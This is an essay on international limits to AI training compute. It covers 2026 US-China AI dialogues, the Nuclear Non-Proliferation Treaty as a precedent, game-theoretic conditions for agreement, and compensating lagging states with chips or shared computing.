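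When Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, he told Donald Trump that the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). They agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents, which both governments announced. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs.

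On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, but that they should have "no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* adds that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

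The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. In an interview the next day, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation. He also said that Nvidia's H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that Washington was curtailing remote access to better ones.

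According to VOA, the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding also requires neither side to give up chips or training.

None of these agreements limits training. The plainest refusal of limits in 2026 came from the leading state, the United States. During the Shenzhen trip, Trump said the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, VOA reported. His position could change, but at present the United States seems less likely to sign than the state that is behind.

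China's habits in trade talks suggest how it might approach a training limit. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, says in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that China has learned to fulfil its promises step by step. China was on course to buy the soybeans it had promised for 2026 but had made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. This is a sensible response to a commitment problem, since a state that delivers everything at once has nothing left to withhold if the other side breaks its word. American officials may still see it as bad faith.

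Other states have avoided choosing between the United States and China. The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’* counts 26 signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and 37 members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July. Kazakhstan has joined both. Australia signed a new Pax Silica statement in November and agreed to an AI safety dialogue with China days later. Singapore wants its systems to work with both countries' technology. Pax Silica promises secure supplies, and China's organisation promises "AI for All". These states evidently want access to AI more than they want to rank above anyone. Most could accept an equal ceiling on training runs, because they cannot afford the runs it would rule out. They would have better reason to refuse a freeze, which would stop them from ever building up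 the chips they lack.

### Which side a limit would favour

The most forceful argument that limits would favour China is the one by Dodge and Hochberg. They expect American companies to obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies did not. Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War are their precedents. They also think that inspectors could not catch violations, since the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with no visible change in anyone's inventory. (Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, as they disclose.)

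That example concerns how people use a finished model, which a training limit doesn't need to control. Large-scale training is easier to detect than use. To train a model with ten times a limit of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, China would need about 325,000 H100s, or a sixth of its chips in the earlier example. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 450 megawatts. China could make the chips harder to find by spreading them over many sites, so cheating would still be possible, but it would be harder than the argument suggests.

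Their other reason is that China is behind and gains by slowing everyone else down. Yet they also cite estimates that Western control over key inputs such as lithography machines has a half-life of five to ten years. If the American advantage will erode, a freeze that both sides obeyed would preserve it for longer, so the United States should want one. Their case against a freeze therefore depends almost entirely on China cheating. Their case against an equal national total is stronger, because that limit would take away much of the American lead even if China complied.

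The evidence that China wants limits is also weak. Dodge and Hochberg point to China's 2025 action plan and its new AI organisation, but they describe these as calling for international cooperation, shared technology and governance frameworks. A state that is behind could want all three while refusing any cap on its own training.

McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, expects such a refusal in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit. He says leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for contributing to the Soviet decline. To the only official AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about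 export controls. McGuire takes this as evidence that China wants talks mainly to get technology. But we would expect the same behavior from a state that might sign in return for the right concessions, and one meeting isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Both readings may be right, but about different agreements. Dodge and Hochberg describe limits that only the United States would obey, while the Global Times describes a slowdown in which China would obey and still be unable to buy chips. Beijing's response to a draft agreement would be better evidence than either reading. If it accepted an equal ceiling with on-site inspectors but rejected a freeze, its real complaint would be unequal holdings. If it accepted any limit but refused inspections, the suspicion of cheating would look much better founded. Another clue is the "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200 that Bessent reports.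 It suggests that Beijing will accept slower progress now to build its own chip industry. If Beijing is that confident in its factories, it would give up more by accepting a freeze.

McGuire thinks the American lead could eventually make a deal possible. He puts the lead at eight months and wants to extend it to 18 or 24 months by closing gaps in export controls. He thinks China would then see it as in its interest to negotiate even modest constraints on American models, and would comply because it feared that superior American models would detect violations.

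The participation condition supports half of this argument. Suppose that tighter controls make the no-limit path 8 points worse for China and 8 points better for the United States. The value of an equal national total would then rise from 12 points to 20 for China and fall from 6 to −2 for the United States. Washington would refuse. A larger lead makes the state that is behind more willing to sign and the leader less willing, without making the agreement more valuable to the two together. That may be why McGuire speaks only of modest constraints on American capabilities. His account of compliance is also one-sided, because the same superior models would leave China few ways to punish an American violation. During a production halt, Washington would have few new chips to withhold, so most of the pressure would have to come from cutting off rentals and existing stock.

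### When fear of accidents outweighs rank

A state that minds its rank will still accept a limit if it fears accidents enough. Let G be the benefit of lower risk to each country, c the limit's cost to the state that pays more, and d the difference between the two countries' costs. Grieco's formula then gives the condition

G ≥ c + kd

For the freeze, c is 10 and d is 6, so a China with a k of 1.5 needs a benefit of at least 19, more than the 16 points in the example. If the accident would take away 400 points instead of 200, the benefit is 32 and China signs. If negotiators can make the two sides' losses from the freeze equal, d is zero and k no longer matters, however jealous the two governments are. So less fear of an accident is needed to reach agreement when both sides lose about the same amount from the limit.

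Whether fear of AI makes Chinese leaders more willing to accept a ceiling, however, depends on what they fear. Leaders who mainly fear American AI as a weapon have a reason to speed up. If they fear an accident in an American laboratory, where the largest models are, they should value a ceiling more, because it would reduce the danger mostly by restraining American laboratories.

McGuire doubts that China's leaders feel this fear, because they have never experienced anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1963, nine months after that crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council tells VOA that AI mistakes will probably keep killing people until a catastrophic one "forces everyone to reconsider". Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take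 over the internet within six to twelve months has not made the Chinese or US government reconsider.

Fear led the Soviet Union to sign the test ban in 1963, when the United States had roughly seven times as many nuclear warheads, about the same ratio as in AI chips today. But the ban applied equally to both countries and left the Soviet Union free to keep expanding its arsenal, which it did. It agreed to freeze missile launchers only in 1972, when its arsenal was much larger and it had more launchers than the United States.

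## How far the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a fair comparison

In the test ban of 1963 and the launcher freeze of 1972, the two largest nuclear powers restrained each other. The objection instead compares a training limit with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which determined who could have nuclear weapons. Nearly all states joined, but a few refused. The comparison also depends on China's position, because China would be one of the privileged states in an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

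### How the treaty divides its members

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), classifies states by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964. Nothing a state does after the cut-off can move it into this group. By its own count, India has tested six times since 1974, but it could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons, so it would have to give up its weapons. Members could amend the definition, but each of the five can veto an amendment.

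Under Article I, the treaty's five recognized nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a state without them make or acquire them. Article II forbids the other members from making or accepting them. A declassified American paper in the National Security Archive calls these two articles the core of the draft. The obligations are very unequal, because Article I restricts what the five may do for others but doesn't limit their own arsenals. Article III requires only the members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

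Those states got two promises in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of related equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and nobody inspects compliance.

The treaty had a first term of 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it. A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

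### The states that refused or hesitated

India made the best-known case against the treaty. It had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. India called for a non-discriminatory treaty in 1965, tried and failed to get outside security guarantees, and decided in 1968 not to sign. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and five more in May 1998.

A few months after India's 1998 nuclear tests, Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to the Indian prime minister, defended them in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998). He asks why nuclear weapons should be dangerous in India's hands if they make the five permanent members of the UN Security Council safer. He says India would accept universal disarmament or equal security for everyone, but not a rule that "arbitrarily divided nuclear haves from have-nots".

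But much of his essay is more about danger than rank. India had nuclear-armed China on one side and Pakistan, which had Chinese help, on the other. Unlike North America, Europe, Japan and South Korea, India was not under any country's nuclear protection. He calls China's help to Pakistan a flagrant violation of the treaty, which is only partly right, because China didn't join until 1992 and much of the reported help came earlier.

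Singh also objects to the treaty's permanence. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and without conditions, which he says made the five arsenals legitimate for ever. He claims that India could have lived with an unused nuclear option in a world that had not formally legitimised the weapons. If he is right, India could tolerate the inequality only while it was temporary.

There are reasons to doubt parts of this account. A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal argued that India was safer in 1998 than ten years earlier, because its relations with China and other neighbours had improved, and that talk of nuclear apartheid had nothing to do with the real motive. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests to a new consensus that India needed the weapons for its security, and to a strong public desire for international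 recognition. Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States after the tests, wrote in a book chapter posted by Brookings (2016) that they reflected differences that had festered for a long time. The principle was probably more than a pretext, since India had argued for it before the treaty existed. But it's hard to believe that India would have built a bomb over the principle alone, without China next door.

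The two other states that have never joined the treaty and have built weapons said even less about discrimination. Pakistan stayed out because India did, and repeatedly offered to sign if India would. Israel, surrounded by hostile states, has never confirmed having nuclear weapons, and joining would have required it to open its reactor at Dimona to inspectors.

France and China fit the objection less well, because the treaty recognised them as nuclear-weapon states and they still stayed out until 1992. France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had signed. China denounced the treaty as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly, even though the treaty would have given China the same legal status as them. Evidently, a state can refuse unequal rules that favour it if it dislikes who wrote them.

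West Germany signed in 1969 but ratified only in 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty a new Versailles "of cosmic dimensions". Both countries had civilian nuclear industries, and they worried that international inspectors would pass their industrial secrets to American and British competitors whose own plants nobody would inspect. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, and Britain made a similar offer. Japan also held out for inspection terms as good as those the European Community's members had obtained. The negotiators left the basic inequality in place but removed some of the commercial disadvantages that came with it, which seems to have been enough for both countries to ratify.

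North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Finke notes that the United Nations doesn't recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has had no visible effect on North Korea's arsenal.

### Why the others accepted it

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

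Most of the 191 states gave up very little by joining. They had no bomb programme and no prospect of one, but they feared that a neighbour would get a bomb. Giving up an option they were unlikely to use made sense if a rival would accept inspections too. The idea of the treaty came from Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and began pressing for it at the UN in 1958.

A second group of states could have built nuclear weapons but relied on American protection: West Germany, Italy, Japan and, later, South Korea. That protection made their own weapons less necessary, and Washington could threaten to withdraw it. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that such threats did much to stop West Germany from building a bomb.

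In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman treat the treaty as collusion between the superpowers, which enforced the ban together because both stood to lose influence as more states acquired the bomb. Joint enforcement matters because a state under pressure from one superpower could otherwise turn to the other for help. The Soviet Union, for example, wanted above all to keep West Germany from getting the bomb, and the superpowers could agree on Articles I and II only after the United States had given up its plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles.

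If Coe and Vaynman are right, the number of signatures is weak evidence of whether the signatories thought the terms fair. It does suggest that two dominant states can impose unequal terms on nearly everyone else when they agree to.

The treaty may also have changed its members' behavior. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for the fact that states with no interest in the bomb were the most likely to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

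The treaty has 191 members, but the states that mattered were harder to win over than that total suggests. By the 1970s, ten countries without the bomb could probably have built one: Argentina, Brazil, Canada, India, Israel, Italy, Japan, South Africa, Sweden and West Germany. This list is rough, and Australia or Switzerland could be added. Only two of the ten, Canada and Sweden, were members when the treaty took effect in March 1970. Italy, West Germany and Japan joined in 1975 and 1976, bringing the total to five, and South Africa, Argentina and Brazil brought it to eight in the 1990s. India and Israel never joined.

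This record is much less encouraging for a training limit. If a production halt lasted three years, states that hesitated as long as West Germany and Japan did would still be outside the agreement when the halt ended. The NPT also worked tolerably well without India, but an agreement to restrain American and Chinese training would not work without both countries.

### Whether peaceful technology bought restraint

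Article IV was supposed to compensate the states that gave up nuclear weapons by giving them access to civilian nuclear technology, but the equipment and training for a civilian programme are also useful for a military one. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. Dodge and Hochberg raise the same problem with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that began spreading civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. They conclude that agreements to share such technology don't restrain a determined state, and may well help it.

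Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) is a statistical study of more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to complete a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat.

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), studied aid from the IAEA itself instead, and separated projects by type. The distinction is useful because Article IV covers cancer treatment and pest control as well as uranium processing. They found that aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle (the production and processing of reactor fuel) made recipients more likely to pursue weapons in the decades after the treaty took effect.

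In both studies, the causation may run the other way, because a government already thinking about a bomb has good reason to ask for help with reactors and fuel. By contrast, Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that between 1954 and 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons than countries without them. A civilian programme makes a bomb easier to build, but it also attracts attention, and sanctions could cut off the foreign fuel and equipment it uses.

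These findings can be partly reconciled, because assistance makes a state more able to build a bomb, while threats and outside scrutiny affect whether it tries. None of the three studies directly tests whether states joined the treaty because of the promised technology, so they don't show how well Article IV worked as an incentive. They do give a reason to prefer incentives that the recipient can't easily use to do what the agreement forbids.

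Access to civilian nuclear technology also lost some of its value as a reward for treaty members. In 2008 the main supplier countries exempted India from their ban on nuclear trade with states that don't accept full inspections. India could then buy reactors, although it had refused to join the treaty for 40 years and had tested and kept nuclear weapons.

### The promise to disarm

States without nuclear weapons complain most about Article VI. The five can reply that the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But most of the cuts came from the end of the Cold War and separate deals between Washington and Moscow. The last of those deals, New START, expired in February 2026,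 and several of the nine nuclear-armed states are modernising or enlarging their arsenals.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice declared unanimously that states must both pursue disarmament talks and bring them to a conclusion. When little followed, 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everyone. The new treaty addresses Singh's complaint about unequal rules, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it has so far bound only states without nuclear weapons.

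The NPT's members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document. This was the first time three review conferences in a row had failed, according to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026). The immediate dispute was over what to say about Iran's nuclear programme. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also each broke down over a single regional issue.

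The draft had already lost much of its content on disarmament before the conference broke down over another issue. According to the United Nations account, the later text dropped criticism of growing arsenals and a statement that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That statement would have answered Singh's objection to the 1995 decision. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames the five nuclear-weapon states for blocking meaningful new steps towards disarmament.

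*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". Yet it also describes general support for the treaty among its members, and the treaty's legal obligations continue. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Inequality has considerably reduced goodwill towards the treaty, but so far very few members have left because of it. That may be partly because leaving is unattractive for a state that has no bomb and whose neighbours might leave too.

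### Forbidding a weapon and limiting a quantity

The NPT gives each state one of two legal statuses, whereas an agreement on chips could set each state's limit at any level. In the earlier example, the United States has 14.4 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million. If China found a freeze at that 7.2 to 1 ratio unacceptable, negotiators could let it add a million, which would lower the ratio to 4.8 to 1. The NPT's negotiators had no intermediate status to offer India in 1968.

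The first few weapons also matter far more than the rest, because a country with a few dozen bombs can deter one with thousands. The NPT therefore denied states without nuclear weapons the ones that matter most. A freeze would leave China with enough chips to train models only months behind the American ones, so in this respect the comparison makes a freeze look worse than it is.

A freeze looks better than the NPT in another respect, because it would hold China to a fixed quantity, as the 1922 naval treaty held Japan. In 1968 the United States had nearly 30,000 warheads and China had a few dozen, but the NPT would have let China build as many more as it wanted. The naval treaty and the 1972 launcher freeze are closer precedents than the NPT for the relationship between the two leading powers. An equal ceiling on training runs doesn't resemble any of these agreements very closely, since it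 gives both countries the same rule.

MIRI's published draft agreement contains something like Article IX, because a country's supply of large models would depend on what its developers had trained before the agreement took effect. The resemblance is weaker for models that anyone can download, since a country that started late could have those too.

### A general-purpose good that wears out

Most governments could renounce nuclear weapons without giving up anything their citizens used, whereas AI chips serve hospitals, banks and phone users as well as armies. Dodge and Hochberg go further and call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count, though their objection applies more to the uses of AI than to chips and training runs.

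How much the difference matters depends on the type of limit. An equal ceiling on training runs that left inference unrestricted would be a bit like the NPT's division, in which a country may run reactors but not build bombs. A freeze on chip holdings would be more like a ban on new reactors. It would require a country such as India to do without chips for harmless work, which is much more than the NPT would have required of it. On this point, states with few chips would have a stronger case against a freeze than India had against the treaty.

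Even nuclear technology does not divide neatly into civilian and military uses. The same enrichment plants can produce reactor fuel and bomb material, and in 2026 the American delegate accused Iran of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. Still, inspectors can measure enrichment. Total FLOP would be a rough equivalent for a training limit, but better methods make a given number of FLOP more dangerous every year.

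Chips also age much faster than warheads. A state with a working weapons complex can refurbish its warheads for decades, so Article IX created a division that could last as long as the five wanted. A country that lost 8 percent of its accelerators a year and couldn't replace them would have half left after a little over eight years, and 12 percent after 25 years, the length of the NPT's first term. If two countries lost chips at the same rate, the ratio between them would stay the same, but their stocks would become so small that whichever bought new chips first would soon be ahead. Inequality in chips would be permanent only if the agreement allowed replacement or kept being renewed, and Singh's complaint about permanence would be much weaker against a freeze that expired.

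### Who would be on the wrong side of the line

The United States and Russia hold about 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads, and the United States and China have about 82 percent of its AI computing. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit and then pressed it on everyone else, China would be in the Soviet Union's position in 1968, not India's. The excluded countries would include India, Brazil and Nigeria, as well as France and Britain, which the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states.

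People who use the treaty as a model for AI divide countries in different ways. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement". States that make advanced AI chips, or the machines and parts for them, would refuse to sell large quantities of the chips to any country that an international AI agency had not found compliant with the agency's safety rules. The agreement would develop in stages. Companies would first record every advanced chip in a registry, which Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could start on their own. Auditors would then trace who is responsible for each chip. Later chips would carry features that confirm their location or let a supplier switch them off remotely. Suppliers would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last stage.

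Belfield would divide countries by their conduct, while Article IX divides them by a date. A country could qualify under his agreement by changing its rules, but India can't qualify under the NPT without giving up its weapons. He concedes that critics could still say the agreement divides countries unfairly, and he thinks big importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. China would then be among the have-nots, and its rivals would judge whether it complied. Belfield replies that his agreement would still be an improvement, because today's export controls give China no way to qualify. That is true, but China might reasonably doubt that the agency would ever find it compliant.

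His plan relies on the threat of withholding chips, which he thinks would be effective because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. A country that stops buying them soon falls behind those that continue. This reasoning fails during a production halt, because almost nobody can buy new chips and last year's chips remain as good as anyone else's. The threat would become effective again when production resumed.

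The Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026) has an example in which China is on the privileged side. Sebastian Mallaby, the host, worries about powerful models that anyone can download, since their makers can't switch them off if terrorists use them. He suggests that the United States and China agree to restrict such models and then make other countries do the same. In return, they would help supply AI to every country that accepted the terms, much as the NPT promised civilian nuclear power. He thinks other countries would have little choice, because they depend on American chips and data centres.

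McGuire, his guest, replies that China didn't join the NPT until 1992. He also doubts that Beijing would honor an agreement, and thinks managing AI jointly with China would be far riskier than keeping a large American lead. But he accepts that rivals can cooperate on narrow safety issues. American and Soviet officials quietly discussed the locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code.

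His point about 1992 is a good one, and it also applies to chips. For more than twenty years the treaty did not bind China, a nuclear power, so Article I did not forbid it to help Pakistan. If China stayed out of an agreement on AI, Huawei could sell accelerators to any state that had refused to join. These sales would matter little for now because Huawei makes so few chips, but they would matter more in a halt that stopped TSMC and left Chinese factories running.

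Countries disadvantaged by a US–China agreement would have more to bargain with than the states without nuclear weapons did under the NPT. Together they have about 18 percent of the world's AI computing, more than China's 10 percent, although American companies own some of it. Some of them also make the equipment used to produce advanced chips or the chips themselves. Belfield names Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, along with the United States, as the places that the supply of advanced chips depends on. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. The four other than the United States are all American partners, so Washington would have influence over them, as it had over West Germany.

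During a halt in chip production, India or Brazil could refuse to join without doing much damage, because neither could get the chips for a much larger training run. Once factories reopened, any country that had refused could start buying chips. If supplier countries such as the Netherlands or South Korea had also refused, the two big powers could not control who bought what, so they would need the suppliers to join before production resumed.

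## Payments and shared computing capacity as compensation

A state that would lose from a training limit might still sign if the states that gained compensated it enough. The compensation could be money, a trade concession, chips, or time on chips owned by others. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, until richer countries agreed to pay them, and the sums turned out to be small. Compensating states for limiting AI training would be harder, especially during a production halt, when most of the world can't make chips, which lagging states want most.

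### When a payment can satisfy both sides

Let V_U be what the United States gains from a limit and V_C what China gains, where a negative number is a loss. If the United States pays China an amount t, both are willing to sign when

V_C + t ≥ 0 and V_U − t ≥ 0

The payment must cover China's loss without exceeding the American gain. Such a payment exists whenever V_U + V_C is at least zero, meaning that the limit leaves the two countries combined no worse off.

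The freeze of holdings in the earlier example costs China 10 points and the United States 4. If it cuts the risk of an accident from 10 to 6 percent, which is worth 8 points to each country, China loses 2 points overall and refuses, while the United States gains 4. Any payment to China between 2 and 4 points would then leave both countries better off than without the freeze. At 3 points, each gains 1. But if the freeze cuts the risk only to 8 percent, China loses 6 points and the United States breaks even, so the United States has no gain from which to compensate China.

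This assumes that a point given up by one country is worth a point to the other. If China gets only 0.4 points for each point the United States gives up, even a payment of 4 points gives China just 1.6, and it still refuses.

If each government cares only about its position relative to the other, no payment can make both better off, because one's gain is the other's loss. Real governments probably care about both their relative position and their own gains. In Grieco's formula, k measures how much a state minds its rival's larger gain. With a k of 1.5, the range of acceptable payments shrinks from 2–4 points to 2.75–3.25. A payment that splits the gains equally still works, but negotiators have much less room for error.

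### Sharing technology to stop a race

In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager model a leader that compensates its rival with technology. Two states research AI over many periods. A state loses 1 point for each period of research, which might produce a discovery and might also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might be "transformative AI", and neither state knows in advance which one will be. The first state to reach it benefits in every later period, and the other is harmed. Ordinary discoveries are useful too, and a state benefits more from them if its rival doesn't have them.

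Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on. The leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a steady supply of tested technology without paying for research. Both also face a lower risk of accidents because only one state is experimenting.

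Whether the deal holds depends on how far ahead the leader is. A laggard close behind would rather try to win, and a leader far ahead has little reason to share. In one example of what Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect, both states cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. At one discovery the laggard races, and at three or more the leader stops sharing. The effect appears when discoveries come often, ordinary AI is moderately valuable, and any single discovery is unlikely to be decisive.

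Surprisingly, the more a leader stands to lose in a close race, the more it will share to avoid one. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refuses to share at any gap. If ordinary AI is less valuable, a large gap can prevent a race by itself, because the laggard gives up or accepts whatever the leader offers.

They also find cases in which sharing technology works but paying cash doesn't. A laggard that takes money and stops its research falls further behind every year, until it could no longer win a race and the leader could stop paying. The laggard would want to break the deal before then, and the leader would expect this and stop paying earlier still, so the deal never starts. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to remain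 a threat. In other cases, only cash works.

Stafford and Trager find that, in some cases, the laggard still prefers to comply with the deal even when it could do research in secret, because secret research costs money and an accident would reveal it.

A training limit differs from this deal because it restrains the leader as well. If both countries had the same ceiling on training runs, the United States couldn't pull away from China by training larger models, or by buying more chips while production was halted. Cash should therefore be a safer form of payment than it is in the model, at least until factories reopen. The bigger difference is that the leader loses any accelerator it gives away, whereas it keeps the knowledge it shares.

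### Paying in chips that nobody can replace

With 14.4 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 2 million in China, a transfer of x million changes the ratio to

(14.4 − x) / (2 + x)

Each chip counts twice, because it leaves one stock and joins the other. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, which gives a rough cost:

| Target ratio | Transfer (millions) | Share of American stock | Value at 2025 prices |
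|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1.28 | 9% | $40 billion |
| 3 to 1 | 2.1 | 15% | $66 billion |
| 2 to 1 | 3.5 | 24% | $108 billion |
| 1 to 1 | 6.2 | 43% | $194 billion |

In an ordinary year, the United States could reach 4 to 1 by letting China buy 1.6 million new chips, which is less than a month of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. It would not have to give up any of its own. During a halt, the chips would have to come out of working data centres, and the owners could not replace them. The chips would also be worth well over $40 billion, because other buyers would want them too.

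A transfer of 1.28 million chips would still affect China proportionally more than the United States, raising China's computing capacity by 64 percent and cutting the United States' by 9 percent. With training runs capped at 10^26 FLOP, China could do about 100 runs at once instead of 60, and the United States about 400 instead of 440. If each country uses its chips for its most valuable work first, the transferred chips would probably be worth more in China than in the United States. But if the United States government cares about its relative position, it would see these changes as a reason to refuse.

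Washington could offer one large batch of chips without removing any from data centres. When Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November, about 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. If they are still there and are not already counted in either side's stock, letting them into China would lower the compute ratio from 7.2 to 5.5. Beijing has itself restricted H200 imports, but it might value the chips more once TSMC stopped production.

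### What Washington could pay with instead

Money is the most flexible substitute. Dennis, Manning and colleagues point out in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025) that a country may prefer cash to goods of equal value because it can choose what to buy. During a halt, though, cash would buy few accelerators. It would mostly bid up the price of existing chips, and American rules would still stop Chinese buyers from importing many of them. Cash also seems a poor fit for China, which has plenty of money but lacks chips. It would suit poorer countries better, but donors might not give much. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

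Relief from export controls could be worth more to China, depending on which controls Washington lifted. A licence to buy new Nvidia chips would be worth little while none were available, but one for chipmaking equipment could be very valuable if Chinese factories were still running, because they could expand while TSMC was closed. However, new production lines take years to build, and the United States could not easily undo the expansion afterwards.

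High-bandwidth memory may be the best thing to offer China in a halt that stops only Taiwan's production. If TSMC closed, the South Korean companies that make this memory would lose their main outlet, while Huawei is short of it. Washington could let them sell some of their idle stock to Huawei without taking any chips out of American data centres. The sales would help China narrow the gap, though, and would be politically very hard to allow if China had caused the halt by attacking Taiwan. The memory would be of no use in an agreed halt that also stopped Huawei's production.

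Lower tariffs or guaranteed supplies of oil and gas wouldn't change the chip ratio, so they would be easier for Washington to offer, and both governments are used to bargaining over them. China imports most of its oil, so guaranteed energy supplies could be very valuable to it in a crisis that disrupted shipping. These concessions are weaker compensation if Beijing's complaint is about chips in particular, because a government that thinks AI will decide the balance of power wouldn't trade its position in AI for lower tariffs.

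### Sharing the use of chips

The United States could also keep its chips and let China use some of them. If China had full-time use of 1.28 million American H100-equivalents, it would have the same computing capacity as if the chips had been transferred to it. The US-to-China ratio would be 4 to 1 for chips in use but would stay at 7.2 to 1 for chips owned.

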